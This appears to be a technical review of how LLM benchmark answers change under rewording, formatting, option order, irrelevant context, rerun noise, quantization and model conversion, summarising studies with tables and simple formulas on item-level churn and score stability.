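Averaged over all models and benchmarks, the share of questions answered correctly under at least one wording was 74.7 points higher than the share answered correctly under every wording. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original wording of GSM8K, 38.2% when it had to answer correctly under every wording, and 99.2% when one correct answer was enough.

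The number of rewordings explains much of this. If a model has an independent 5% chance of failing on each wording, it will answer all 20 wordings correctly only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. A model can therefore be right 95% of the time on every wording and still have an every-time score close to Phi-4's.

In the follow-up by Faghih and colleagues, the median model scored about the same as Phi-4 on GSM8K, but its every-time score was 77.8% with about seven wordings. At the same failure rate, again assuming independence, 20 wordings would lower the every-time score to about 49%. The remaining gap to 38.2% must come from the model, harsher rewordings or faulty ones.

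Thakur and colleagues also counted how many problems change as rewordings accumulate, using about 13 per problem. Converted to shares of all problems, their figures are:

| Rewordings per problem | Problems with at least one changed result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 8 | 59% |
| 10 | 62% |
| About 13 | 67% |

The first row shows ordinary churn between two wordings, which is the figure to compare with other studies. At 20%, it is near the top of the range that Faghih and colleagues found on GSM8K in their first study, from 8% for GPT-4.1 to 23% for Qwen3 0.6B. If every problem were equally likely to change, 13 rewordings would have changed about 95% of them, so the changes must cluster on certain problems. Testing more rewordings could still reveal more changes. Thakur and colleagues read the flattening of the curve as a sign that eight or ten are nearly enough, but they measured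 each row against the full set of 13, so the curve had to approach its maximum there.

### Do stronger models lose more?

Thakur and colleagues also concluded that the best models' scores depend most on wording. Across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, losses minus gains had a correlation of 0.98 with the original score.

Part of this is arithmetic. A model can only lose items that it had right and gain items that it had wrong. Let p be the original score, λ the share of right answers that some rewording breaks, and γ the share of wrong answers that some rewording repairs. Then

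losses − gains = λp − γ(1 − p) = (λ + γ)p − γ

Even if λ and γ were identical for every model, net losses would rise in a straight line with the score. Dividing the losses by the number of right answers removes this effect. On GSM8K it reverses the conclusion:

| Model | Original score | Losses, share of all problems | Losses, share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.8% | 56.8% | 60% |
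| Phi-4 | 93.4% | 55.2% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.6% | 63.8% | 77% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.4% | 45.6% | 94% |

Mistral 7B lost nearly all of its correct answers, while the two strongest models kept about 40% of theirs. This agrees with the first study by Faghih and colleagues, in which larger Qwen3 models were steadier than smaller ones.

### Who checks the rewordings

No person checked the rewordings or the marking in *The Wording Effect*. When Thakur and colleagues had other models write and validate the rewordings and mark the answers, the average gap fell from 74.7 points to between 60 and 62. The order of the tested models hardly changed, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the size of the gap.

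Some of the transformations, such as removing content and adding ambiguity, can also change the problem itself, and the validator had to catch every case in which this happened. The most damaging transformation, which splits a problem into smaller questions, turned 48.9% of right answers wrong, while adding white space did so for 11.7%. In the paper's example, the original problem gives the thickness of some books and asks for the total. The split version, which the paper prints with some text cut, asks several questions about the books but contains no measurements. Phi-4 replied that it had insufficient information. If the full version also left out the measurements, Phi-4 was right, but the test counted its answer as wrong.

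Thakur and colleagues found that different models tend to fail on the same transformations, and took this to mean that the fragility comes from the rewording. But models would also fail on the same transformations if the rewording had made the questions faulty.

The set-up seems to have other problems too. Qwen3 8B scored 48.0% on the original GSM8K problems in this study but 93.2% in the one by Faghih and colleagues. Different samples of problems can't explain a gap that large.

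Models used as validators or markers are also sensitive to wording, which adds another source of variation. *JudgeSense* (2026) reworded the instructions given to model judges and found that, on all four of its main tasks, their verdicts agreed less across rewordings than across reruns with the same instructions.

Model-written rewordings may also be too easy. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to paraphrase six multiple-choice benchmarks in three ways and recorded the largest drop in each model's score. The drop averaged 0.38 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.66 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a model may tidy up a question when rewriting it, or that models may find model-written text easier to handle. Either would make the tested models look steadier than they would be with real users.

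### Multiple-choice and opinion questions

The largest paraphrase study by number of questions is *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025). It tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each in its original wording and five paraphrases by GPT-4o mini. On average, a model chose the same option under all six wordings for 70% to 85% of questions, depending on the benchmark. Correctness changed on fewer than the remaining 15% to 30%, because switching between two wrong options leaves the answer wrong.

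Rewording the questions barely changed the models' ranking. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was above 0.9 on every benchmark. But scores mostly fell. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did better on the original wording than on typical mixtures of original and reworded questions, and only one did worse.

Lunardi and colleagues suspect that models had seen the original questions in training. Older benchmarks showed slightly more score drops, which fits this idea, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. Faulty paraphrases would also lower scores, and nobody checked these by hand. As evidence of their quality, Lunardi and colleagues point out that the number of distinct answers rose as they added paraphrases. But that number can't fall as paraphrases are added, even if they are bad. Another objection to the memorisation explanation, from Faghih and colleagues, is that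 models often fail the original wording but succeed on a paraphrase, which memorising the original wouldn't cause.

A model can be consistent and still inaccurate. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, Lunardi and colleagues found that the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate. Several of the weakest had nearly identical scores of about 24%, as if they picked the same option number for every question. Among larger models, consistency and accuracy rose together.

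Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared three factual benchmarks with three surveys of opinions and values, including the Political Compass Test. For each question they measured the share of prompt variants that produced the model's most common answer. Across all kinds of variation, this share averaged 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for opinion questions. When they paraphrased only the instruction around the question, the averages were 0.938 and 0.888. Formatting and the order of the options account for most of the remaining instability. Opinion questions have no correct answer, so a changed answer is neither a gain nor a loss, but it may change the political position a researcher attributes to the model. Kamal and colleagues therefore advise against treating a single answer as a stable belief.

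### Having the model rephrase the question

A model that can answer a question in some wordings but not others might do better by trying several wordings itself. Faghih and colleagues tested this on part of SimpleQA. They prompted the model to write several paraphrases of the question, use them to work out what the user meant, and then give one answer.

| Model | Correct, before → after | Incorrect, before → after |
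|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0% → 5.8% | 39.2% → 54.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% → 2.0% | 3.7% → 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5% → 1.1% | 2.4% → 21.8% |

The share of questions answered correctly rose by 0.6 to 3.1 points for six of the seven models. But five of those six also gave many more wrong answers, because they declined fewer questions. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose by 3.1 points and its incorrect answers by 28.7, so the share of its attempts that were correct fell from 19% to 15%. That is worse for a user who would rather hear "I don't know" than a wrong answer.

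Self-paraphrasing clearly helped only GPT-4.1, which gave 2.4 points more correct answers with almost no extra errors. On the SimpleQA questions in the main experiment, the share of questions it answered correctly at least once across all wordings was 10.9 points above its original score, so self-paraphrasing recovered about a fifth of that potential gain.

Taking the most common result across wordings barely raised GPT-4.1's score on SimpleQA, from 38.3% with the original wording to 38.4%. The score was 49.2% when at least one correct answer across the wordings was enough. To reach that higher score, a user needs a way to recognise the right answer, such as a set of tests for a piece of software.

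## Changing the format and the surrounding text

Besides the question, a typical multiple-choice prompt has an instruction, separators such as colons and line breaks, a letter for each option, and sometimes a few worked examples, which make it a "few-shot" prompt. In everyday use, pages of unrelated text from earlier in a conversation may also come before the question. A tester can change any of these without changing the wording of the question.

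### Early results on formatting

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only the formatting of few-shot prompts. Llama 2 13B's accuracy could differ by up to 76 points between two formats with the same meaning. The effect persisted with larger models, more worked examples and training to follow instructions. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so a comparison in a single fixed format could favour either model by accident.

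Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, tested how such changes affect a leaderboard. They ranked 11 models on MMLU, then replaced the letters A to D with rare symbols, moved every correct option to the same position, or changed the scoring method. Models moved by up to eight places. When they shuffled the options in three subjects, Yi-6B lost 8.3 points and fell from third to ninth, while Llama 2 13B Chat gained 6.0 points and rose from ninth to fifth.

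### How much of this comes from the grading?

A good objection to these early results, which are about total scores, is that the grading method may cause some of the score changes. Many older evaluations compare the probabilities that the model gives to the options, or search its reply for an exact string. If a new template leads a model to write out the right option when the grader accepts only its letter, the answer is marked wrong.

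Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that older scoring methods account for much of the reported sensitivity. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates, and compared those methods with a model judge that was given the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's scores ranged from 25% to 90% under probability scoring. The standard deviation was 28 points with that method and 0.5 points with the judge.

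Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found an extreme case in their own scoring code. When they asked five small models to reason step by step on ARC-Challenge, the average score fell from 79.6% to 14.2%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Their scorer checked for the answer letter only at the start of the reply or of its last line, but the models had put it in the middle of a sentence. A more flexible scorer scored the same replies at 75.5%.

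Rigid grading can produce large swings in the total, but Hua and colleagues' data suggest that it doesn't explain changes on individual items. To check their judge, they had people mark one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. All 12 answers got the same mark on 88% of SimpleQA questions and 86% of ARC-Challenge questions, but on only 68% for MATH and 52% for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Hua and colleagues read these figures as high agreement. Yet on nearly half of the GPQA questions, the model was marked right under some templates and wrong under others, even though people did the grading.

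Twelve templates give an item many chances to change, so the churn between two templates is lower. It follows from the agreement statistic that Hua and colleagues report, Fleiss' κ, which compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected if the sets of correct answers were unrelated:

churn = (1 − κ) × 2p(1 − p)

where p is the average score. On GPQA κ was 0.67, so churn between two templates was about a third of the unrelated figure and at most 16.5% of questions. On MATH it was at most 10.7%. With 50 questions per benchmark these are rough figures, but they are far from zero.

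Other studies that grade free-form answers have found similar results. In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) gave open models the MATH problems under ten prompts and used algebra software to check whether pairs of answers were equivalent. Accuracy varied by 2 to 7.9 points, and no model's answers matched in more than 69.8% of pairs. The change of prompt didn't cause all of that disagreement, because the highest match rate was still only 74.6% when the prompt stayed the same and only the random seed changed, at temperature 0.7. Some of the mismatches are also between two wrong answers, which don't count as churn.

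A model judge is itself somewhat sensitive to format. Yorke rewrote the instructions to the Arena-Hard judge and counted how often the winner became the loser. Adding a set of criteria, or asking only for a label, produced 2.2 to 3.3 points more reversals than rerunning the judge. Presenting the task as coding assistance made no clear difference. Yorke's judge had no answer key, so its task was harder than the one Hua and colleagues set.

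Some large effects on total scores also look real. Karmakar and Chatterjee moved the instruction away from the text to be classified. All five models lost 6 to 47 points of accuracy on two tasks where the text is a single sentence, but the same change had little effect on two reasoning benchmarks. Mistral 7B fell to 43% on a task with two possible labels, which suggests that it often gave no usable label. The models may have treated a lone sentence, separated from its instruction, as text to continue.

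The clearest counterexample is *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026). Frontier models in that study scored 97% to 99% on the American law school admission test whether they were given no added prompt, an instruction to act as an expert, or a constrained answer format. At these scores, churn between any two of the conditions can't exceed 6%.

Small edits to a question can change a model's answer even when the grader doesn't have to interpret free text. *perturber* (2026), a software tool for making harmless edits to questions, includes early results on ARC-Challenge, with the options held fixed and the model's top-ranked option taken as its answer. In one case, doubling a space turned a right answer into a wrong one. Swapping easily confused words changed around fifty answers per model but left each model's accuracy almost unchanged.

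### Different worked examples

The effect of changing the worked examples in a prompt is easy to confuse with run-to-run noise. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), models sorted 198 portraits into real and AI-generated after seeing some labelled examples. Changing the examples changed 25.7% of answers across all the models. When the study reran four models with nothing changed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 1.5% of its answers, Qwen3-VL 2.0%, GPT-5.5 9.1% and GPT-5.4 11.6%. The examples clearly matter for Claude and Qwen, but most of the instability measured in the OpenAI models was run-to-run noise.

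Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-level Randomization*, gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 eight sets of worked examples on three benchmarks. Scores from the best and worst sets differed by up to 12 points. Comparing the best of eight runs with the worst exaggerates the effect, and two of the benchmarks had only 100 items. With 100 items, a noise floor of 10% would by itself spread eight runs over about six points.

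### The order of the options

Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, studied 41 open-weight models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They tested each question in every rotation of its options. Each new rotation moves the last option to the front and shifts the others down by one letter, until every option has appeared under every letter. Their flip rate is the share of items on which the model's chosen option changed in at least one rotation. It differs from churn because it includes changes from one wrong option to another. But an item that doesn't flip is either right in every rotation or wrong in every rotation, so churn between two rotations, and therefore the score difference, can't exceed the flip rate.

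Accuracy in turn limits the flip rate. Every item that flips has at least one wrong answer among its K rotations, so if A is the accuracy over all rotations,

flip rate ≤ K(1 − A)

With four options and 95% accuracy, at most 20% of items can flip. The measured flip rate fell steeply as accuracy rose (rank correlation −0.95), and the pattern also held where this limit had no effect.

For each model and benchmark, the flips occurred mostly on items where the model's two leading options had similar probabilities. If we pick one item that flipped and one that didn't, the flipped item has the smaller gap between those probabilities about 85% of the time. The pattern held even among items the model got wrong in every rotation, so question difficulty alone doesn't explain it. Ok and colleagues leave open whether this uncertainty causes the flips.

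They also compared two remedies. One, called PriDe, estimates how much a model favours each letter and divides that preference out. The other runs each question with the options in the given order and in reverse, multiplies each option's two probabilities, and picks the option with the largest product.

| Remedy | Score range as the correct letter changes | Model pairs that swap ranks | Accuracy | Items with the same wrong answer in every rotation |
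|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 points | 15.4% | – | – |
| Dividing out letter preference | 9.6 points | 15.4% | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Given order plus reverse | 8.2 points | 10.6% | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |

The two remedies had similar effects on the score range, but dividing out the letter preference left the flip rate almost unchanged, while combining the two orders removed about a third of the flips. When the orders were combined, many of the items that stopped flipping settled on a wrong option.

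Option order also affects comparisons between models. Nalbandyan and colleagues moved every correct option on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, to the same letter, and repeated this for each letter. Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 3.1 70B scored 70.5% and 69.5% with one order, but 75% and 63% with another.

### Irrelevant text before the question

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measured the effect of putting meaningless text before a question. They tested eight models on 500 questions from each of MMLU-Pro, SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam (a collection of very hard expert questions) and 190 from GPQA. They made ten such texts, each 10,000 tokens long, from random strings of three to eight letters, leaving out anything that resembled a common English word.

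Each model attempted every question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it, twice for each of the ten contexts, all at a temperature of 1.0. Zhang and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning or, where that wasn't possible, set it to the lowest level. GPT-5.4 mini graded all the answers.

Let sᵢ₀ be the solve probability of item i without added text and sᵢⱼ its solve probability with context j. The average effect of the M contexts on that item is

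Δᵢ = (1/M) Σⱼ sᵢⱼ − sᵢ₀

The average of Δᵢ over all items is the change in the total score. Zhang and colleagues added two measures. Instability is the average size of the change, whatever its direction:

instability = (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|

Worst-tail degradation is the average fall in solve probability among the tenth of items that the added text harmed most. If solve probability rose by 10 percentage points on half of the items and fell by 10 points on the other half, the total score would not change, but instability would be 10% and worst-tail degradation would be 10 points.

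Δᵢ first averages over the ten contexts, so an item that five contexts help and five harm by the same amount counts as unchanged. Instability can therefore understate the effect of any one context.

Both measures would be above zero even if the added text had no effect. If an item's solve probability is 0.5, its solve rate will differ by about 13 points, on average, between two sets of 20 attempts. Taking absolute values stops these differences from cancelling, and selecting the worst tenth picks out the unluckiest items. To estimate this bias, Zhang and colleagues simulated a baseline and ten contexts by drawing from the attempts without added text, then computed both measures. They repeated this 1,000 times and subtracted the average from the observed values. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, chance accounted for 2.1 of the 6.7 points of instability and 10.6 of the 36.8 points in the worst tenth.

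As a check, they chose the worst tenth using half of the attempts and measured its fall using the other half. This gave a fall of 29.0 points for GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 26.2 from the subtraction. The fall was larger than the subtraction gave in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, so the published figures below are probably a little low.

| Model, on MMLU-Pro | Score without added text | Change in total | Instability | Fall in worst tenth |
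|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 points | 2.4% | 10.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 points | 4.6% | 26.2 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 points | 4.3% | 19.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 points | 4.8% | 15.9 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 points | 5.4% | 21.4 points |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 points | 8.3% | 47.3 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4% | −0.6 points | 3.6% | 15.3 points |
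| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 points | 5.9% | 17.6 points |

Instability is the rises plus the falls, and the change in the total is the rises minus the falls, so we can estimate both. For GPT-4.1, the rises and falls were each just over two points and cancelled out. For GPT-5.4, falls of about 3.4 points outweighed rises of about 1.3.

GPT-5.5 was the steadiest of the models without reasoning. On all four benchmarks, its total score changed by at most 0.9 points, its instability was at most 4.9%, and its score on the worst tenth of items fell by at most 12.2 points. Mistral Large 3's score on its worst tenth of GPQA items fell by 53.2 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, however, scored 8.5 points higher on GPQA with the meaningless text than without it.

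Rigid grading can't easily explain these results, because a model graded every answer and two of the benchmarks had free-form questions. The errors were also substantive. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compare right and wrong answers to the questions on which GPT-5.4's accuracy had changed by more than 20 points. On MMLU-Pro, 62% of the new errors were calculation mistakes, and on SimpleQA nearly all were factual errors.

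### Which items change

The affected items differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' item-by-item changes was 0.00. Two models' lists of their 50 most harmed items typically shared about eight items, compared with five expected by chance.

Measurement noise could hide a real overlap between models, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether each model's pattern was repeatable. When they split one model's attempts into random halves, the changes in the two halves correlated at 0.73 on average on MMLU-Pro, which showed that it was. They calculated that a true correlation of 0.30 between models would still have appeared as at least 0.22. A developer therefore can't use one model's failures to predict which items another model will start getting wrong when text is added.

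Three model judges also rated how ambiguous each question was, and their ratings had almost no correlation with GPT-5.4's changes. The model's uncertainty was a slightly better predictor. Zhang and colleagues measured it as s(1 − s), where s is the solve probability without added text, so it is highest for items that the model solves half the time. The rank correlation between uncertainty and the squared change was 0.21, though with so few attempts per item, even a perfect relationship would have produced only about 0.43. Uncertainty can therefore help identify items that are likely to change, but it had almost no correlation with whether they got better or worse.

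Even ten tokens of meaningless text had some effect. Longer text generally had a larger effect, although GPT-5.5's worst-tenth figure stopped growing after 100 tokens. Length also changed which items the models did worse on. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens and by 10,000 tokens had a correlation of only 0.08. Random web pages and earlier questions and answers, which are closer to what models are given in practice, had similar effects and affected some of the same items.

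Reasoning made models much more stable. When GPT-4.1 worked through the MMLU-Pro questions step by step, its instability fell from 4.3% to 1.3%, and the drop in its worst tenth shrank from 19.7 to 6.4 points. GPT-5.4 with low reasoning effort nearly matched GPT-5.5, but going from medium to high effort did not shrink the drop in the worst tenth any further. The figures in the table come from models answering with little or no reasoning, so they are probably too pessimistic for models that reason at length.

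### Varying the format from item to item

Every format suits some items and models better than others. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt often changes with the test conditions, especially when the tester can do only a few runs, so choosing one best format to use throughout can be unreliable. Li and colleagues proposed instance-level randomization instead. In each run, every item gets its own random choice of worked examples, instruction, format and option labels. The tester averages the scores over several runs.

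This works because of how the items' results combine. The variance of the total score over N items is

(1/N²) [Σ Var(i) + 2 Σ Cov(i, j)]

where the second sum covers every pair of items. If one format applies to the whole run, it tends to push many items in the same direction, so the covariances are mostly positive and the total swings. If each item has its own format, the pushes are nearly independent and mostly cancel. The first sum, each item's own variance, stays the same.

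Suppose a 1,000-item benchmark has two possible formats. The model solves 600 items under both and 200 under neither. It solves 120 only under the first format and 80 only under the second, so it scores 72% under the first and 68% under the second.

| Choice of format | Total score | Standard deviation of the total | Items that switch between two runs, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random format for the whole run | 72% or 68% | 2.0 points | 100 |
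| A random format for each item | about 70% | 0.7 points | 100 |

Randomizing by item reduces the variation in the total from 2.0 to 0.7 but leaves average churn at 10%. A larger benchmark would widen the gap between the two figures, because only the 0.7 would shrink.

Li and colleagues found the same thing. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, the correlation between items fell from 0.457 to 0.119, while the variance of each item barely changed, from 0.204 to 0.197. These correlations seem too high to cover every item, since on a 100-item test they would imply a standard deviation of around 30 points in the total. They may include only items whose results varied. Li and colleagues needed about three runs instead of six or seven to bring the standard deviation of the average score down to 2 points.

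The method gives a better estimate of a model's average score across formats and a fairer comparison between models. It does not help a customer whose software uses one fixed format and depends on particular items.

### Training for steadier answers

Making results on individual items steadier requires changing the model. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam (Sadrieh, 2026), compared several ways of training models to cope with different phrasings and templates. Across four models, a template was rarely the best or worst for every item. On average, 54% of the variability in item-level results came from interactions between particular templates and particular items, which choosing a single template cannot remove.

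The usual approach is to train on several phrasings of each instruction. Each phrasing produces a gradient, which specifies a change to each of the model's parameters, and training applies the average. Sadrieh found that for 57% of the parameters, the gradients from at least two phrasings had opposite signs. Averaging cancelled about a fifth of the gradients' total size.

Sadrieh developed two methods that deal with these conflicts before averaging. Prompt-TIES discards the smallest changes, finds the direction of the majority of changes to each parameter, and averages only the changes in that direction. Prompt-DARE instead discards changes at random and scales up the rest to compensate; the remaining steps are the same. In models where training could adjust all the parameters, the two methods nearly halved the variance of results on individual items, with little loss of accuracy.

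Ordinary training on many phrasings gave the highest accuracy but didn't reliably make results on individual items more stable. Two methods that penalise a model for treating phrasings differently also didn't do so reliably, because their gains on the training tasks did not carry over to new tasks.

Standard post-training, which turns a raw model into an assistant, may even make results on individual items less stable. Zhang and colleagues added 1,000 tokens of meaningless text to the prompts and measured the change in the probability of the correct option, for Google's Gemma 4 12B before and after post-training. The model's MMLU score rose from 58.5% to 78.5% with post-training, but the fall in probability for the worst-affected tenth of items grew from 24.5 points to 40.7.

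## Compressing a model, and why gains offset losses

Quantization stores each of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, in fewer bits, usually eight or four instead of sixteen. This saves memory and makes the model cheaper to run, but it introduces a small rounding error into almost every weight. Unlike a new version, which is meant to improve on the old one, a compressed copy is meant to replace the original without users noticing a difference.

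Developers usually check a compressed model by comparing its total score with the original's. In 2024, Dutta and colleagues showed that this check can miss many "flips", their term for answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They applied six quantization schemes to Llama 2 and Yi chat models and tested the compressed models on seven tasks. Scores mostly stayed within about two points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

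The 13.6% churn came with a 2.4-point fall in accuracy, so it isn't an example of a steady score. However, an 8-bit copy of Yi 6B had exactly the same accuracy as the original on MMLU, with 3.6% churn. An 8-bit copy of Cohere's Command R+ matched the original's 69.5% on the word problems of GSM8K, with 12.4% churn. Small models and hard tasks generally had more churn. The gentlest scheme, which rounded the weights to 8 bits but kept the intermediate calculations at 16, changed at most 1.4% of MMLU results.

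### How much of the churn comes from compression

Dutta and colleagues didn't measure how much churn the original models would have shown if they were simply rerun. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) raised this objection in *When LLMs get significantly worse* and made that comparison. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 items from six benchmarks, then changed one thing at a time.

| Change | Score | Losses | Gains | Churn |
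|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (same command again) | +0.02 points | 163 | 168 | 1.3% |
| One GPU instead of eight | +0.01 points | 302 | 305 | 2.4% |
| Different type of GPU | +0.14 points | 327 | 363 | 2.7% |
| 8-bit weights and calculations | +0.04 points | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% |
| 4-bit weights | −1.73 points | 1,816 | 1,378 | 12.6% |

Most of the churn in the compressed copies is therefore real, but the noise floor varies a lot between benchmarks. Of the 331 results that switched in the plain rerun, 328 were on a mathematics test where the model writes out long solutions. The noise floor was 6.6% on that test and zero on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. The 8-bit copy's churn was 16.0% on the mathematics test and 7.1% on MMLU-Pro.

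In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) separated the sources of churn more finely. They tested two of Cloudflare's "decision models", which pick one option from a fixed list, on 2,400 questions. Their figures count every changed decision, including changes from one wrong option to another.

| Change | 9-billion-parameter model | 27-billion-parameter model |
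|---|---|---|
| Restarting the server | 0–0.83% | 0–0.92% |
| Different serving software | 0.25–0.33% | 0.54–0.67% |
| Different batch size | 0.33% | 0.62% |
| Different kernel | 0.42% | 0.58% |
| 8-bit copy | 0.88–2.12% | 1.04–1.62% |
| 4-bit copy | 5.79% | 3.50–5.67% |

Every 4-bit copy changed a number of decisions well above the noise from restarts. One kind of 8-bit copy was barely distinguishable from that noise, changing 21 decisions on the smaller model compared with 20 for the noisiest restart.

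Restarts were noisiest for a 4-bit copy of the larger model. When Blagojevich and Sunderland started it three times, pairs of starts differed on between 4 and 22 decisions, so a single rerun could have understated the noise floor fivefold. The three starts changed nearly the same number of the original model's decisions (137, 139 and 137), though not exactly the same ones.

Compression can amplify other kinds of noise. Serving software often saves its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuses it later. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that this reuse makes repeated runs diverge, and more so in quantized models. Blagojevich and Sunderland report that the share of agent runs that diverged rose from 37.4% at 16 bits to 82.5% at 4 bits. These are differences in output, and the study did not claim that accuracy fell. But because the compressed model can vary more between runs,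 rerunning only the original can give too low a noise floor for comparing the two.

### Converting a model for another device

Before a model can run on a phone or a specialised chip, a program called a converter has to translate it, and this step often includes quantization to 8 bits. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) ran four image classifiers and one text classifier through four widely used converters. In all 34 conversions that kept full 32-bit precision, translation alone did not change the model's decision on any input.

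Of the 14 standard 8-bit conversions of image models, ten lost accuracy. The other four kept their accuracy but changed 2.4% to 4.1% of decisions on 7,854 images. In the 4.1% case, the converted copy of the classifier ResNet-50 got 114 images wrong that the original had classified correctly, and got 102 right that the original had missed. About 100 more images changed from one wrong label to another, so churn between right and wrong answers was 2.8%.

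A converter sets its rounding scale using a small sample of inputs, here 256 images. Rane built the same 8-bit ResNet-50 twice with different samples, and the two copies disagreed on 3.4% of images, nearly as often as one of them disagreed with the original. A developer who rebuilds a compressed model with the same recipe should therefore expect a somewhat different set of mistakes.

### Close calls change first

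One of Rane's examples shows a typical change. The original ResNet-50 gave a photograph a probability of 0.14 of being a golden retriever and 0.12 of being a cocker spaniel. After conversion, the probabilities were 0.12 and 0.16, so the model's top answer changed to cocker spaniel. A small disturbance can change the top answer only when the margin, the gap between the model's top two answers, is small.

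Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, turned this into a formula. They studied reward models, which give answers a score and so help to train other models or to pick the best of several answers. On the benchmark RewardBench, a reward model is right about a pair of answers if it gives the better one the higher score. Let m be the difference between the two scores, and suppose that quantization adds a random error to it, centred on zero with standard deviation σ. The preference reverses when the error is larger than the margin and points the other way. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this happens with probability

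P(change) = Φ(−|m|/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An exact tie reverses half of the time, a margin of one σ about 16% of the time, and a margin of two σ about 2%.

In 30 combinations of reward model and 4-bit scheme, between 89% and 100% of the changes occurred at margins below two σ. The formula overestimated the total number of changes in all 30, usually by 20% to 45%. It was less accurate for ordinary language models acting as judges. For one of them, it predicted that 23.6% of verdicts would change, but 37.6% did, because judges also changed verdicts that had seemed unlikely to change.

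The same pattern appears in language models that fill in many words of a text at once. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) examined two of them. When the margin between the top two tokens was below 0.1, quantization changed the choice 47% of the time in one model and 51% in the other, close to the 50% that the formula predicts. In Blagojevich and Sunderland's smaller model, the original gave its top option a probability below 0.7 on 16% of the questions, and those questions accounted for at least 86% of the changed decisions in every compressed copy.

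Margins also explain why small models change more. Shewale and colleagues found that a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters had margins below two σ on 25% of its comparisons, against 7% for one with 8 billion. Unfamiliar questions have a similar effect. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) compressed a small decision model to 4 bits, which changed 4.3% of its decisions on the kind of questions it was trained for and 21.4% on questions from public benchmarks. Only 4% of the familiar questions had close margins, against 59% of the public ones. A compressed model that changes little on its developer's own test may therefore change several times as much on a customer's questions.

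Only some forms of compression behave like random noise. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 802 compressed or disturbed copies of 19 models with their originals. The share of positions where the top token changed was close to the average probability that moved between tokens (median ratio 1.05). Khan and Tiwari found nearly the same ratio, 0.92, when they rounded weights and tested familiar questions. When they deleted whole layers instead, the ratio was 0.07, because the model became much less confident in all its answers but the top answer seldom changed.

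Because changes cluster at small margins, a short test can find them. Before making any conversion, Rane picked the 200 training images with the smallest margins in the original model. One 8-bit copy of ResNet-50 changed the decision on 51 of these images, compared with 10 of 200 random images. Treating any changed decision on the 200 small-margin images as a warning flagged all 40 image-model conversions that changed at least 0.5% of decisions on the full set, and none of the exact conversions.

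### The balance condition

Small margins explain which items change, but not why about as many answers become right as become wrong. Dutta and colleagues found this balance puzzling for two reasons. A model that scores 80% has four times as many right answers to lose as wrong ones to fix. On a four-option question, a right answer can also change to any of three wrong options, while a wrong answer can be fixed only by changing to the one right option.

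The proposed explanation is that models tend to be less sure when they are wrong. On MMLU, the difference in probability between Llama 2 70B's top two options averaged 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. The published totals imply that about half of the changed wrong answers became right, presumably because the right option was often the model's second choice. If the model had picked at random among the other three options, a third would have become right.

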